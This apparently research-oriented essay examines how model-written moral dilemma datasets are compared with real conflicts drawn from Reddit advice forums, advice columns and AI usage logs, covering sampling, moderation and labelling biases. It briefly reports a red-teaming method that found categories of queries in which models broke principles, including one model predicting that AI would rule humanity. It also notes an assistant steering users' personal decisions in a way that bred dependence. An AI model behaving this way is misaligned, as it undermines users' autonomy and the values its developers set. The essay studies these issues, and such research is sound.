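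Measuring diversity with an embedding model can also count nearly identical dilemmas as distinct. Zhang and colleagues give an example of two questions that are just far enough apart to qualify. In both, a parent is considering a startup job with 70 to 80 hours of work a week, has a child who wants a soccer coach, and remembers a father who was always working. The researchers kept such pairs because models may still answer them differently. That is reasonable when looking for faults in models, but the two questions describe nearly the same human conflict.

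Implausible cases are also hard to notice without real ones for comparison. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) compares three model-written sets of 1,000 queries each with 1,000 real queries submitted to a document search system. Queries in one model-written set averaged 6.5 words, close to the real average of 7.0, but only 0.2% were single words, compared with 8.8% of the real queries. Search queries are much simpler than dilemmas, so a dilemma set could differ from real conflicts in many more ways that an average would hide.

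Some errors in model-written dilemmas are obvious without comparing them to real ones. Liu and colleagues found 1,240 supposed user messages that contained stray text from the model that wrote them, such as a refusal to write a student's essay. They replaced 952 and dropped the scenarios they couldn't repair. A well-written dilemma that nobody would ever have is much harder to detect.

Model-written sets can also lack some of the high-stakes cases that are supposed to justify them. Zhang and colleagues report that genuine biological and chemical risks are under-represented in their scenarios because safety measures blocked many attempts to write them. Liu and colleagues left out values concerned with extreme risks for a similar reason. Ignoring real-world frequencies lets researchers include rare and dangerous conflicts, but only if the model they use will generate them.

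### A minimum list, with weights set by purpose

One compromise is to use real records as a minimum list of conflicts to cover. Every kind of conflict in the records gets some dilemmas, and researchers can add other kinds, such as those AI agents face. They can also combine several records without deciding which has the right frequencies, since a conflict that appears in any of them goes on the list.

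Poole and Jahanbakhsh also combined a constructed set with a real record, but they started with the constructed set. They took 132 pairs of values from Schwartz's theory, had a model write about a dozen scenarios for each pair, and kept 1,501 scenarios. They then found 23 value tensions in WildChat, which shows that such conflicts arise in practice, but 23 cases are far too few to show which of the 132 pairs occur.

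Real records can also keep a search for faults realistic. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that fixed tests miss rare failures, while software that refines individual prompts finds wordings that users are unlikely to type. Using public data such as WildChat, they trained one model to describe categories of queries and another to write natural queries within a category. Their software then searched for categories in which a tested model often broke a given principle, adjusting only the categories and leaving the wording of the queries to the second model. They report that this search found worse failures than trying categories at random, across seven models and twelve principles. One small model, asked in Chinese for a long timeline of future technology, often predicted that AI would rule humanity.

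The search scores a category by how badly the model behaves in it, regardless of how common the category is, so real-world frequencies don't limit the search. Developers could then count the matching queries in a usage log to decide which faults to fix first.

Researchers can also apply weights after a test. In the earlier example of letters about telling the truth, the synthetic set gave a misleading average of 75%, but it is still usable if the model has the same rate on real and synthetic conflicts of the same kind. Multiplying the model's rate for each kind by that kind's share of the letters and adding the results gives 0.7 × 20% + 0.2 × 50% + 0.1 × 90% = 33%, the model's actual rate on the letters.

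The result is now less precise, because only 10 of the 100 synthetic dilemmas are about family secrets and those 10 determine most of it. If each dilemma is an independent draw, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is about 9 percentage points. It would have been 4 points if the set had copied the proportions of the letters, and 5 points if it had been split equally between the three kinds. Equal quotas like those in *DailyDilemmas* would therefore be only slightly less precise here than copying the letters' proportions, and they would give a better estimate for the rarest kind.

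Developers can weight the same results differently for different purposes. To learn how a model behaves on an average day, they can use the frequencies in a usage log. If they are worried about harm, they can multiply those frequencies by how serious they estimate a mistake would be. To compare kinds of conflict, they can weight each kind equally. But weights can't make up for a kind of conflict that is missing from the set.

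## Whose conflicts reach advice forums, and which of them are real

A minimum list of conflicts can only be as complete as the records it is drawn from. Some groups post on advice forums far more than others, and moderators reject posts on certain subjects. Language models have also written some of the posts since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so comparing a model-written set with recent posts partly compares model output with other model output.

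### The people who post

Reddit's users are disproportionately young. Yudkin and colleagues put the share aged 18 to 29 at 44%, compared with about a fifth of American adults. Suppose quarrels with flatmates account for 20% of young people's dilemmas and 2% of everyone else's. They would then make up 9.9% of dilemmas on a forum with Reddit's age mix, but only 5.6% among American adults. Because some older people do post, the age skew affects how often each dilemma appears more than which dilemmas appear at all. But a dilemma faced mostly in old age, such as whether to move a husband with dementia into a care home, may be too rare on the forum to appear in a small sample.

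It is less clear how gender affects the record. Roughly 64% of Reddit's users are men, according to *A history of the advice genre on Reddit* (Reagle, 2025). The share may be lower among people who post on AITA, since boyfriends are among the people they mention most often. This is only a hint, because some of those men are the boyfriends of the writer's sister or friend. Newspaper columns had mostly female readers throughout the twentieth century, which may partly explain any differences between their letters and forum posts.

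Reddit is most lopsided in language, with an estimated 97% of its posts and comments in English. Yudkin and colleagues expect obligations to relatives to be even more prominent in the dilemmas of collectivist societies, where people put more weight on family and group harmony. A synthetic set could therefore cover AITA well and still lack conflicts that are common in much of the world.

Researchers can't simply reweight the posts to match a population, because Reddit users don't have to give their age, gender or country. A survey is a better remedy. Yudkin and colleagues ran one whose frequencies correlated at 0.73 with the forum's. The result is reassuring about age, but everyone surveyed lived in the United States. Checking other countries would require surveys there, in the languages people use at home.

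### What the question selects

Posters on AITA ask readers to judge them. In 89% of the posts that Yudkin and colleagues studied, the poster had done the thing being judged. Conflicts in which fault isn't the issue seldom fit this format.

The question also attracts people who are unsure whether they were wrong, or who hope to hear that they weren't. Someone who knows they did something terrible has little reason to ask. Readers usually side with the writer, and have done so more often over time. About 55% of posts were labelled NTA ("not the asshole") in 2019, and 72% in the five months from November 2022. People who have done serious wrong still face dilemmas, for example about whether to confess, so such dilemmas may look over-represented in a synthetic set only because the forum has so few of them.

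Readers also get only the writer's account. The forum's instructions ask for both sides (quoted in The New Daily, 2024), but the writer describes both. In the first post, from 2013, the forum's founder, Marc Beaulac, described a dispute over the office air conditioning. He had to wear a suit, and a colleague who came in dressed for the beach complained of the cold. He told her to put on a sweater and left the air conditioning on. She might have described the conflict as one over who gets to set the temperature in a shared room. A coder who sees only his post will record the values he mentions, and software may then fail to match his post with a synthetic dilemma told from her side. Chiu and colleagues avoided this problem in their manual check by accepting dilemmas told from another person's point of view.

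AITA's rules also make posts about future choices scarce. According to Reagle, they tell moderators to remove any post that asks for advice, even if it also asks for a judgement. People can still ask whether they would be in the wrong if they did something, but the forum offers little room for someone who doesn't know what to do. The r/Advice forum, which Bhatia and colleagues used, has nearly the opposite rule and forbids posts that only seek approval. Each forum accepts posts that the other removes, so using both is an easy remedy.

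### What the rules bar

Moderators banned more subjects as AITA grew. Reagle reports that by late 2024 the forum no longer accepted stories about romance, sex, health, revenge or violence. The ban on romance probably applies to posts about the relationship itself, because r/AmItheButtface, which Beaulac created to take some of the overflow, invites people whose main question is about a hookup or a breakup. The ban can't cover every quarrel between partners, since many posts mention a boyfriend.

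Rarity, the ban on health, or both could explain why medical dilemmas are missing from the 47 topics that Nguyen and colleagues found. Reagle doesn't date each ban, so the one on health may have come after the posts they studied. But the absence of health dilemmas among posts made under the ban is no evidence that they are rare.

Comparing a synthetic set with AITA can miss a large gap in the set, because the forum bans some subjects. If those subjects made up 30% of real conflicts and the set contained none of them, the set could cover 100% of the conflicts on AITA but at most 70% of all real conflicts.

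Other forums accept many of these subjects. r/AskDocs takes health questions and r/relationship_advice takes breakups, though each has its own rules. For instance, r/relationship_advice refuses posts involving anyone under 18. Combining forums is a good way to list the conflicts that occur.

Pooling posts across forums works badly for weighting dilemmas, because the number of posts in each forum also depends on how popular the forum is. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) tracked monthly posts in several kinds of forum. In the years before ChatGPT, forums for emotional support gained about 11% a year relative to hobby forums, while those for idle curiosity lost about 18%. Pooled weights would therefore have shifted every year even if people's lives had stayed the same.

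Researchers should also record which rules applied when people wrote the posts. This is hard because Reddit doesn't date its forums' rules. Reagle had to look for old versions in the Internet Archive, which had saved only some of them. Enforcement is also changing. Horne (2026), in *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules*, describes an optional tool that uses language models to judge whether a post violates the intent of a rule. Moderators choose whether the tool flags such posts or removes them. If it removes them, the mix of conflicts left on the forum will depend partly on the model's judgments.

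### Writing for an audience

AITA grew from 35,000 members in January 2018 to 2.1 million in June 2020. Diggit Magazine's *r/AmItheAsshole* attributes this to Reddit's front page, which promotes the most popular posts from across the site. Podcasts and video channels then retell the stories, including one TikTok channel with 3.5 million followers. Reagle notes that some writers post updates because they know how many people are following. An audience that large gives people a reason to post their most dramatic conflict and perhaps embellish it. How much this changes the mix of conflicts is hard to measure, because nobody can count the dull ones that people didn't post.

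Other people stay away because of how readers react. A user interviewed for Mic's *Reddit's Am I the Asshole forum has become a hotbed* would never ask AITA about affairs, inheritance or parental responsibility, because she knows what attitude to expect. All three subjects are still fairly common there, but reluctance like hers affects how often they appear and whose version readers see.

Votes and verdicts are an uncertain guide to which conflicts divide people. Reddit removes nearly 2 million fake votes a day, according to MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By AI Stealth Marketing In Brand Citation Race* (2026). Even when verdicts are genuine, seeing other people's can change a reader's own. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026), Chen, Shin and colleagues asked 2,159 people to judge AITA dilemmas, showed some how other users had voted, and asked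 again. Of those who saw only the split between the verdicts, 15.9% changed their verdict or became less confident, compared with 5.3% of those who saw no votes. AITA's readers can see earlier comments too, so a post may look one-sided partly because of who replied first. This matters for Chiu and colleagues' check, because its 30 posts came from r/AITAFiltered, where a bot collects posts on which no more than 70% of the votes agree.

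Columnists select letters differently. Newspaper space is limited, so printed letters are much shorter than AITA posts. An editor who has just run three letters about wedding invitations may also skip any more that arrive. Printed letters would then underrepresent common conflicts and overrepresent rare ones. Measuring this effect would require access to the unprinted letters.

### What researchers filter out

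Researchers then remove more posts. Yudkin and colleagues cut 509,230 posts to 369,161, mainly by requiring at least five comments per post. The discarded 27.5% could differ from the posts they kept, of which 2.3% involve privacy violations. If 5% of the discarded posts did, the overall share would be 3.0%, almost a third higher.

The 5,090 posts for human coding were drawn in equal numbers from those that readers mostly condemned, mostly excused or disagreed about. This is sensible for training a classifier, but it gives the sample a far larger share of condemned behaviour than the forum has. Anyone who reuses the human labels as a reference distribution would first have to correct for this imbalance.

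Datasets built for experiments are even further from the forum's mix of dilemmas. Chen, Shin and colleagues used 135 dilemmas, each with at least 50 verdicts. They deliberately included many controversial ones and kept 32 of the 47 topics, preferring those that people discuss often. That suited their question about how people change their minds, but the selection removes rare conflicts, which matter most for a coverage check.

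Keeping only the titles of posts can make different conflicts look the same. In one title from the dataset, the writer asks whether it was wrong not to tell a partner about being a millionaire. Readers can't tell from the title whether the writer was afraid of being used, had promised relatives to keep quiet, or had never found the right moment, each of which would be a different conflict.

Researchers can find out what a filter removed with little extra work, by coding a random sample of the discarded posts in the same way as the ones they kept. By the 3/*p* rule, a sample of about 300 would probably include at least one example of a kind of conflict that makes up 1% of the discarded posts.

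### Stories that people made up

People invented stories for forums long before they had chatbots to help. Moderators can't verify a quarrel between two anonymous people, so suspicious readers do the checking. According to Reagle, users of r/AmITheAngel, a forum for discussing AITA posts, often call out posts they think are fake. Their accusations can't be used to estimate how many posts are fake, because readers miss convincing fakes and suspect true stories that sound strange.

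The harm done by an invented forum post depends on the conflict it describes. A made-up quarrel about splitting a restaurant bill adds nothing false to the list of conflicts that occur, because people do have such quarrels. Made-up stories mostly distort how common each kind of conflict appears, presumably in favour of dramatic ones. But if someone invents a kind of conflict that nobody has ever had, the list will wrongly include it, and a model-written set that lacks it will seem less complete than it is. Researchers can guard against this by counting a kind of conflict only if it also appears in a second record, such as a survey. Finding it in several posts is weaker evidence, because popular stories attract imitators.

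### How many posts AI writes

A chatbot can invent the whole conflict in a post, embellish a real one, or just correct the spelling. Estimates of how many posts are AI-written differ partly because they treat these cases differently.

The highest estimate is from an AITA moderator, who told Wired in December 2025 that the model-written share could be up to half. Datomancer's personal blog post *how much of reddit is just ai slop* (2025) gives a figure for AITA, and Gilbert's *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now* (2026) gives one for all of Reddit. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, and Ibrahim and Zaki used detectors, programs that estimate from a text's wording how likely it is that a model wrote it.

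| Source | Period | What it measures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AITA moderator, in Wired | December 2025 | A moderator's impression | Up to half |
| Datomancer | May 2025 | AITA posts that AI may have written | 23% |
| Gilbert | September 2026 | Reddit as a whole | About 5% |
| La Cava and colleagues | 2022–2024 | Long comments in 51 forums | Monthly peaks of up to 9% in some forums |
| Ibrahim and Zaki | 2021–22 compared with 2024–25 | Extra rise in AI-written posts in informational forums, relative to hobby forums | 2 to 3 percentage points |

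The detector studies omit some posts that moderators see; Ibrahim and Zaki excluded everything that users or moderators had deleted. Gilbert, who moderates a history forum on Reddit, credits volunteers like herself with keeping the site's share of AI text so low. If moderators remove much of it, AI text makes up a larger share of the posts submitted than of those that remain. Moderators don't catch everything, as the title of Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman's *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (2023) suggests.

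A moderator may also count posts that a person wrote and a chatbot polished as AI-written, but detectors often miss these. Ibrahim and Zaki calibrated theirs on posts that models wrote from only a real title, and they acknowledge that results may differ for text edited by people.

La Cava and colleagues counted a text as machine-written only if the detector assigned that a probability of at least 99%, and they ignored texts shorter than 250 tokens (roughly 190 words). Lowering the threshold to 95% doubled their estimate. But some of the text they counted may be human. Their highest peak, about 8.5%, came from comments on r/teenagers in February 2023, and the detector had already flagged text there before ChatGPT existed. They attribute those early flags to older text generators, but false alarms seem at least as likely, since much of the text had no punctuation and repeated itself.

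Their figures for posts are more relevant here than those for comments. They didn't study AITA, but they included r/AITAH, a rival forum with looser moderation, in a group of support forums. No forum in that group had more than 4.2% machine-written posts in any quarter, and the one that reached 4.2% wasn't r/AITAH. But their data end in December 2024, a year before the moderator's estimate.

Ibrahim and Zaki's result doesn't directly contradict the moderator, because they measured a difference between forums. If the share of AI-written posts had risen by 20 points in every forum, they would have found no difference. They scored 274,411 posts and say they can't tell what share of them AI wrote.

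Their scores still make the highest estimate hard to believe as the share of posts written wholly by machine, at least in the forums they studied. In their calibration, machine-written posts scored between 1.56 and 2.48 units higher than human ones. If models had written half of the posts in 2024–25, the average score should have risen by roughly 0.8 to 1.2 units. In the forums for emotional support, which include r/relationship_advice, it fell by 0.08. Scores fell in every group, so something else may have pushed them down, but only a very large change in how people write could have offset a rise of that size. AITA wasn't in the sample and could have a higher share of machine-written posts than similar forums.

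People's suspicions can also be wrong. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) follows a Reddit forum whose members guess whether media are real or AI-generated, and reports that the odds of their mistaking authentic material for AI rose by about 16% a month. Moderators who read AI-written posts every day could become oversuspicious in the same way.

Most likely, models wrote a few percent of the surviving posts outright, and people used them to edit a larger share that nobody has measured well. Datomancer's 23% could be right if it includes edited posts, but it is weak evidence because it is a blog's count of posts that are only potentially AI-written.

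### What this does to a coverage measurement

A synthetic set will probably match posts that models wrote better than posts that people wrote, because models tend to favour the same themes. If models wrote a share *a* of the reference, measured coverage is

(1 − *a*) × coverage of human posts + *a* × coverage of model-written posts

Suppose a synthetic set has a counterpart for 70% of all the posts and for 95% of the model-written ones. Its coverage of the human-written posts then depends heavily on what share of the posts models wrote.

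| Share of reference written by models | Coverage of human posts |
|---|---|
| 0% | 70% |
| 5% | 69% |
| 23% | 63% |
| 50% | 45% |

The error is too small to worry about at 5%, but at 50% the set would appear to lack a counterpart for less than a third of the human conflicts when it actually lacked one for more than half.

Posts polished by a chatbot are less of a problem when people, rather than embedding models, do the matching, because the conflict is still real and a coder can see what it is about. An embedding model may place a polished post close to a synthetic dilemma because of its style, unless researchers first put every text into the same format.

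This problem may affect some existing comparisons. The 30 posts that Chiu and colleagues checked were posted between February and May 2024. If AI wrote or helped write 23% of them, that would be about seven posts. The Moral Dilemma Dataset also draws on posts from 2024.

Keeping only the most popular posts from r/AITAH would probably raise the share that are machine-written. La Cava and colleagues found four quarters in which posts there flagged as machine-written received significantly more net upvotes than human ones. The difference was modest. Ignoring ties, a random flagged post would have received more net upvotes than a random human one about 57% of the time. On r/tifu, where people confess to blunders, the opposite happened in one quarter.

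### Using only older posts

Dropping every post that an AI-text detector flags would miss many edited posts and remove some human ones. Detectors are also more likely to wrongly flag some groups, such as non-native English speakers. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) tested an older detector on 59,947 Reddit posts, and the detector flagged 1.9% of posts by people who were probably autistic, compared with 1.5% of the rest. The gap is small, and some of the flagged posts may have been AI-written. Still, a filter that removes some groups' posts more often adds to the biases in who gets counted.

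A simpler remedy is to use only posts from before ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022. Earlier programs could generate text, but few people used them, and their output was usually poor. The main collection that Yudkin and colleagues built already qualifies, because it ends in July 2021.

The drawback is that the posts are now at least four years old, so they contain almost no dilemmas about chatbots, such as whether to tell a friend that a chatbot wrote the speech for her wedding. About 17 of the 40 months in the 2018 to 2021 collection also fell during the COVID-19 pandemic. The forum was growing quickly, so those months probably supplied more than their share of the posts, and disputes about masks and cancelled weddings may be more common in the collection than they are today.

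Whether this matters depends on how quickly the mix of conflicts changes, which researchers can measure with the old posts alone. Ibrahim and Zaki similarly repeated their analysis at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed, to see how much forums changed without it. For dilemmas, one could calculate the total variation distance between the mix of conflicts in posts from 2019 and 2021, though the pandemic makes these two years an unusually hard test. The older weights are probably still usable if the distance is small, but not if it is large.

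People might also have started taking some conflicts to chatbots instead of forums, which would make the old posts a poor guide to what forums receive now. Ibrahim and Zaki found no sign of a large move away from forums. In the first six months after ChatGPT's release, posts in the informational forums rose by an estimated 5.1% relative to hobby forums, and the data rule out a relative fall of more than 3.4%. But what people ask about could have changed even if the number of posts didn't, and the study didn't include AITA.

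The older posts are the better source for a list of the conflicts that occur, because conflicts such as relatives quarrelling over money have continued since 2022. A new survey could add the kinds that have appeared since then and give a rough idea of how common they are. Its answers would need some checking, because those that Yudkin and colleagues had to discard from their survey included a few from ChatGPT.

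## What usage logs leave out

Usage logs are recent and large, and they contain conflicts that old forum posts lack. But a conflict appears in the published results only if someone raises it with the assistant being studied, the researchers' filters keep the conversation, a model detects the conflict, and enough other people have asked about something similar.

### The people in the log

A log covers one company's customers for a limited period. Anthropic cautions that Claude's users are not a representative sample of the population. Tamkin and colleagues also left out business customers, so their results would not include an employee who asks her firm's assistant whether to report a colleague. Adding other companies' logs would help with both problems, but collecting more conversations from the same users would not.

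A study's choice of period is easier to fix. Anthropic's study of personal guidance covers March and April, when Americans file their tax returns, so questions about money may have been unusually common. The mix of requests can also change within months. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) covers conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from April to September 2024. Simple factual questions fell from 62.4% of requests in the first ten days to 49.2% in the last ten. Individual users changed little, and most of the shift came from new users with different habits. Repeating a study several times a year would reveal such changes.

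People whose chats appear in a public log have also agreed to share them. *AI Fiction in the Wild* reports that users had to consent twice before Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected their chats for *WildChat*, and that the second notice warned that their data might be published. Someone wondering whether to leave her husband might well have stopped at that notice. But users didn't need an account, and *Trust No Bot* (2024) suggests that this way of collecting chats may have encouraged sensitive or forbidden requests, so it is unclear whether WildChat has too few private conflicts or too many.

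WildChat's bias towards heavy users is clearer. Hicke and Tomlinson compared the subjects of WildChat and Copilot conversations using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is lower when two distributions are more alike. The divergence was 0.28 for people who had used Copilot on at most ten days and 0.19 for those who had used it on 26 or more, so WildChat more closely resembles the conversations of heavy users. Even among light users, creative writing made up 21.6% of WildChat conversations and 3.5% of Copilot's.

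A few people can produce much of what a log contains. In WildChat, 2% of the users who asked for fiction produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations. When *AI Fiction in the Wild* counted only one conversation per user, fiction fell from 34% of the English conversations to 7.1%. Value conflicts are so rare in WildChat that one persistent user could also distort how common each kind appears to be. If one person had written five of the 23 requests in which Poole and Jahanbakhsh found a value tension, all about the same family quarrel, that quarrel would make up 22% of the recorded conflicts.

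Counting one conversation per user, as Anthropic did for its guidance study, prevents this but discards the other conflicts of anyone who had several. It measures the share of users who have a given conflict, while an assistant's average behaviour depends on the share of conversations that involve it.

### How privacy thresholds remove rare conflicts

Privacy-preserving analysis discards groups with too few users or conversations. This protects people with unusual problems, but it also hides those problems from a coverage check, which is supposed to find them. If a log contains 10,000 conflicts, each from a different person, a minimum group size of 50 removes any group that makes up less than 0.5% of the log.

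| | Number of kinds | Conflicts of each kind | Total conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common kinds | 20 | 400 | 8,000 |
| Rare kinds | 100 | 20 | 2,000 |

The threshold removes all 100 rare kinds. A synthetic set with just the 20 common kinds would then appear complete, though it covers only 80% of the conflicts. A better set, with all 120 kinds, would score no higher, and its 100 rare kinds would look invented.

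A larger sample would help only if it were much larger. Each rare kind in the example makes up 0.2% of the conflicts. By the 3/*p* rule, about 1,500 random conflicts give a 95% chance of including a particular rare kind at least once. About 31,000 give a 95% chance of including it at least 50 times. At the rate Poole and Jahanbakhsh found, researchers would have to search more than 13 million first messages to collect that many conflicts. A large AI company could do this, but even rarer kinds would fall below the threshold.

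Actual thresholds may be lower than 50. Huang and colleagues report some values that occurred in about 0.01% of their subjective conversations, or roughly 30. But a conflict involves a pair of values, and most pairs are rarer than either value alone. If two values each appeared independently in 1% of conversations, they would appear together in 0.01%.

Rare conflicts can also disappear into larger groups. Clio's algorithm assigns every conversation to a group, so a question about reporting a violent brother might end up under "advice on family disagreements". Tamkin and colleagues checked 5,904 assignments by hand and found that, on average, 3% of the conversations in a group didn't clearly belong there. That hardly affects a summary of what most people ask, but the 3% could include many of the conflicts that a coverage check is meant to find. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio isn't useful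 for finding rare behaviour.

Anthropic also keeps the number of groups secret, because knowing it could help people work out how much coordinated misuse would go unnoticed, so outsiders can't calculate how rare a conflict has to be for the thresholds to hide it. The thresholds are a policy choice, and Anthropic doesn't apply them in safety investigations, where a few authorised staff can see small groups. Those staff could in principle check a list of rare conflicts and publish only whether each one occurs, though even that might reveal too much about a very unusual case.

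### What the filters discard

Huang and colleagues' subjectivity filter probably keeps most openly stated dilemmas, since its instructions give "Should I become a vegetarian?" as an example of the most subjective level. A question about the symptoms of diabetes counts as mostly objective. A woman deciding whether to take away her father's car keys might ask a similar question about dementia, and the filter will discard the conversation unless she mentions the keys.

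Six reviewers checked the filter on 90 conversations. The filter correctly kept or rejected 97.8% of them and gave 94.4% exactly the right level. This is good accuracy for studying values in general, but conflicts are so rare that small errors could matter. If the filter had wrongly rejected just 1% of the 391,790 conversations it discarded, about 3,900 conversations would have been lost. At the rate in WildChat, the full sample of 700,000 conversations would contain only about 1,600 conflicts. The check is too small to show how many of those the filter lost. Reviewing a few thousand rejected conversations from users who had given permission would give a much better estimate.

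Anthropic's 2026 study misses other conflicts because its definition of guidance excludes questions asked in general terms. A man who has read his wife's messages may ask whether spouses have a right to privacy to avoid admitting what he did. The definition also excludes people who have already decided what to do and want help doing it. A synthetic dilemma about writing a misleading reference for a friend could therefore seem unrealistic only because the study didn't count such requests. Collecting more conversations under the same definition would not correct this.

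Filters on public logs can remove conflicts too. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) uses a version of WildChat that excludes toxic conversations, leaving 837,989, about 19% fewer than the full release. Toxicity detectors may flag a victim's description of abuse as well as a threat. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* leaves out explicit conversations and those too ambiguous to categorise. Such filters suit studies of ordinary use, but they make people's lives look less troubled than they are.

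### Labels from the same model

In Anthropic's studies, Claude models label conversations with Claude. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this may bias the labels, for instance towards describing Claude's answers as helpful. If Claude also wrote the synthetic set, measured coverage could be too high. For example, a user may say that she can't bear to shame her mother, and Claude may label this "family harmony". If Claude also tends to write dilemmas about family harmony, the two will match even if the user's real concern was shame.

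The human checks suggest that obvious labeling mistakes are uncommon. Reviewers accepted the labels for Claude's values in 98.8% of 80 conversations, those for users' values in 93.8%, and those for Claude's response to users' values in 90.0%. But the reviewers saw the model's labels and reasoning, which may have made them more inclined to agree. The conversations came from users who had submitted them as feedback, and nobody tested whether the reviewers agreed with one another. A sample of 80 would also have a 45% chance of missing an error that affects 1% of conversations.

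Labelling errors are especially damaging when the thing being labelled is rare. At the WildChat rate, a million conversations would contain 2,300 conflicts. A model that recognises 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other conversations would flag 2,070 real conflicts and about 9,980 false ones. Most of the resulting list would be wrong, and a good synthetic set would seem to have large gaps when compared with it. Collecting more data would not make the list more accurate, because the number of errors would grow in proportion.

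Looking for conflicts only among requests for guidance works much better. If a quarter of 1,000 such requests involve a conflict, the same model would flag 225 real conflicts and seven or eight false ones. But this approach misses any conflict that the definition of guidance excludes.

### Values that users don't state

Huang and colleagues give two figures for how often users express values that seem to contradict each other. Their model listed values for the user in 45.1% of the subjective conversations (it listed none in 54.9%). But when it labelled how Claude responded to users' values, it treated such values as present in 64.3%.

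The difference probably comes from the instructions. The model had to rely on what the person stated outright when listing a user's values, but when labeling Claude's response, it first considered what the user "expresses or strongly implies". That broader standard led it to find values in more conversations. In at least 59,000 conversations (19.2%), the model treated the user as having values but listed none.

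This gap matters more for conflicts than for single values, because a conflict is recorded only if both sides are. A woman may write that her mother expects her home for the holidays and her boss expects her at work. She hasn't stated a value, but most readers would see a conflict between family and duty. The stricter count is about 70% of the broader one. If each side of a conflict had a 70% chance of being stated, independently of the other, both sides would be stated in only 49% of conflicts.

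In one WildChat conversation that Huang and colleagues use as an example, a user asks ChatGPT to prove that currency trading is forbidden under Islamic law, and the model lists religious conviction and adherence to Islamic law as the user's values. That list contains only one side of the conflict if the user was also tempted by the money, and there may have been no conflict at all if the user was writing an essay.

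Privacy is a good reason to list only stated values, but the records will then be incomplete however many conversations are collected. Studies that ask volunteers about their own conversations could show which values people most often leave unstated.

### Questions that depend on the product

People tend to ask an assistant questions they expect it to answer well. Suppose 1,000 users a month face a conflict about a career and 1,000 face one about an affair. If 600 ask about the career but only 60 ask about the affair, because the others expect a lecture, the career conflict will look ten times as common in the log. Collecting more data from the same assistant would not correct this.

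There is some evidence that the product affects what people ask. *Search Arena* (2025) reports that people are more likely to ask for current information when an assistant can search the web. In Huang and colleagues' samples from one week of 2025, their filter counted 43.1% of conversations with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as subjective, compared with 62.1% of those with the older Claude 3 Opus. People may have chosen Opus for different tasks, but differences between the models' answers could also have affected the filter.

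Early habits may also keep some dilemmas out of the logs. Hicke and Tomlinson found that the Copilot users they followed asked about fewer subjects over time and used the assistant for fewer kinds of task, with declines of roughly 10% to 30%. Someone who starts out using an assistant for spreadsheets may never think of asking it about a sister's debts.

An assistant's answers could also lead users to ask more questions. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes long conversations in which an assistant told users what to do about dating, spending and careers, and the users repeatedly asked whether something was okay. The assistant's verdicts may have encouraged more such questions, or these users may have wanted verdicts from the start. Either way, a log would contain more small decisions that many people make without asking anyone.

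In 22% of the conversations in Anthropic's guidance study, people mentioned that they had also sought support elsewhere, for example from relatives or professionals. But the conversations don't show whom people would have asked if Claude hadn't been available, or which problems they took only to others.

Usage logs are suitable for estimating an assistant's current behavior because they contain the questions people ask it today, including those its design encourages. To find out which conflicts people have, or what they might ask a better assistant, developers need a source outside the product, such as a survey.

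### Who can check a log

Most researchers can't inspect company logs. Tamkin and colleagues mention that competition discourages companies from releasing usage data, because rivals could use it to learn about their customers. Microsoft's Copilot conversations can't be released, and Hicke and Tomlinson reported only totals for more than 200 users. They repeated their analysis on WildChat partly so that others could examine the method.

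Readers have to trust companies to report awkward subjects. *AI Fiction in the Wild* points out that recent usage reports from OpenAI and Anthropic don't mention erotic content, although 10% of the English conversations in WildChat were sexually explicit. The companies may have included it in a broader category, but conflicts about sex could be left out of a published summary in the same way.

Huang and colleagues published their instructions to the model and the frequency of each value. Others can use the frequencies to regroup near-synonyms or see how rare a value is, but not to count conflicts between values. They also obtained very similar results from a second sample, taken shortly afterwards with a newer Claude model. This suggests that the results are stable over a short period, but it doesn't rule out labelling errors, because the same errors would probably affect both samples.

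The public alternatives are smaller and older. A later release of WildChat contains 4.8 million conversations and runs to July 2025, but its later months include huge numbers of near-identical automated prompts. Hicke and Tomlinson therefore limited their main analysis to conversations from before September 2024.

But researchers can read the conversations in WildChat, so they could apply the published instructions to a few thousand of them and compare the model's labels with their own. This would show how often the labels omit a side of a conflict or add one that isn't there, and so how far to trust similar labels on conversations that only a company can see.

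## Where the real records disagree with one another

Forums and usage logs omit different conflicts, so a synthetic set can seem to have too few dilemmas about work compared with a log and too many compared with a forum.

### AITA beside Claude

The most common situations on AITA concern family (21% of posts), the office (8.4%) and weddings (4.2%), according to Yudkin and colleagues. In Anthropic's sample of requests to Claude for personal guidance, the largest domains were health (27%), career (26%), relationships (12%) and finance (11%). The two lists look very different, but the researchers also defined their categories differently.

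| | AITA | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Period | April 2018 to July 2021 | March and April 2026 |
| What people asked | Whether they were in the wrong | What they should do |
| Source of the categories | Software grouped similar posts | Researchers chose nine domains in advance |
| Source of the names | The most prominent words in each group | The researchers |

Some categories have no counterpart in the other record. Claude's nine domains don't include family, so a quarrel with a sister would probably count as a relationship question and one about a toddler's bedtime as parenting. A dispute over who pays for a wedding could go under relationships or finance. The 21% and the 12% therefore don't establish that family matters more on AITA.

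The office and career categories are closer, but complaining about a colleague who steals lunches is different from deciding whether to change jobs. The magazine Nautilus calls AITA's office group "the workplace", a broader term that would also include restaurant kitchens and warehouses.

The difference in how common health dilemmas are is too large for the categories to explain easily. Weddings were the third most common situation on AITA, at 4.2%, so no group of health posts can be larger than that. Health posts could be scattered across several small groups, but Nguyen and colleagues found no medical topic on the forum either.

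Many of the requests may not involve a value conflict, so the log doesn't necessarily contain many more value conflicts about health. Physical health was also fairly rare in the r/Advice dilemmas that Bhatia and colleagues studied.

In how often work comes up, r/Advice is closer to the usage log than to AITA. Professional and financial concerns were among the most prominent in r/Advice dilemmas. AITA's small share of work dilemmas may therefore have more to do with the question its posters ask than with who uses Reddit.

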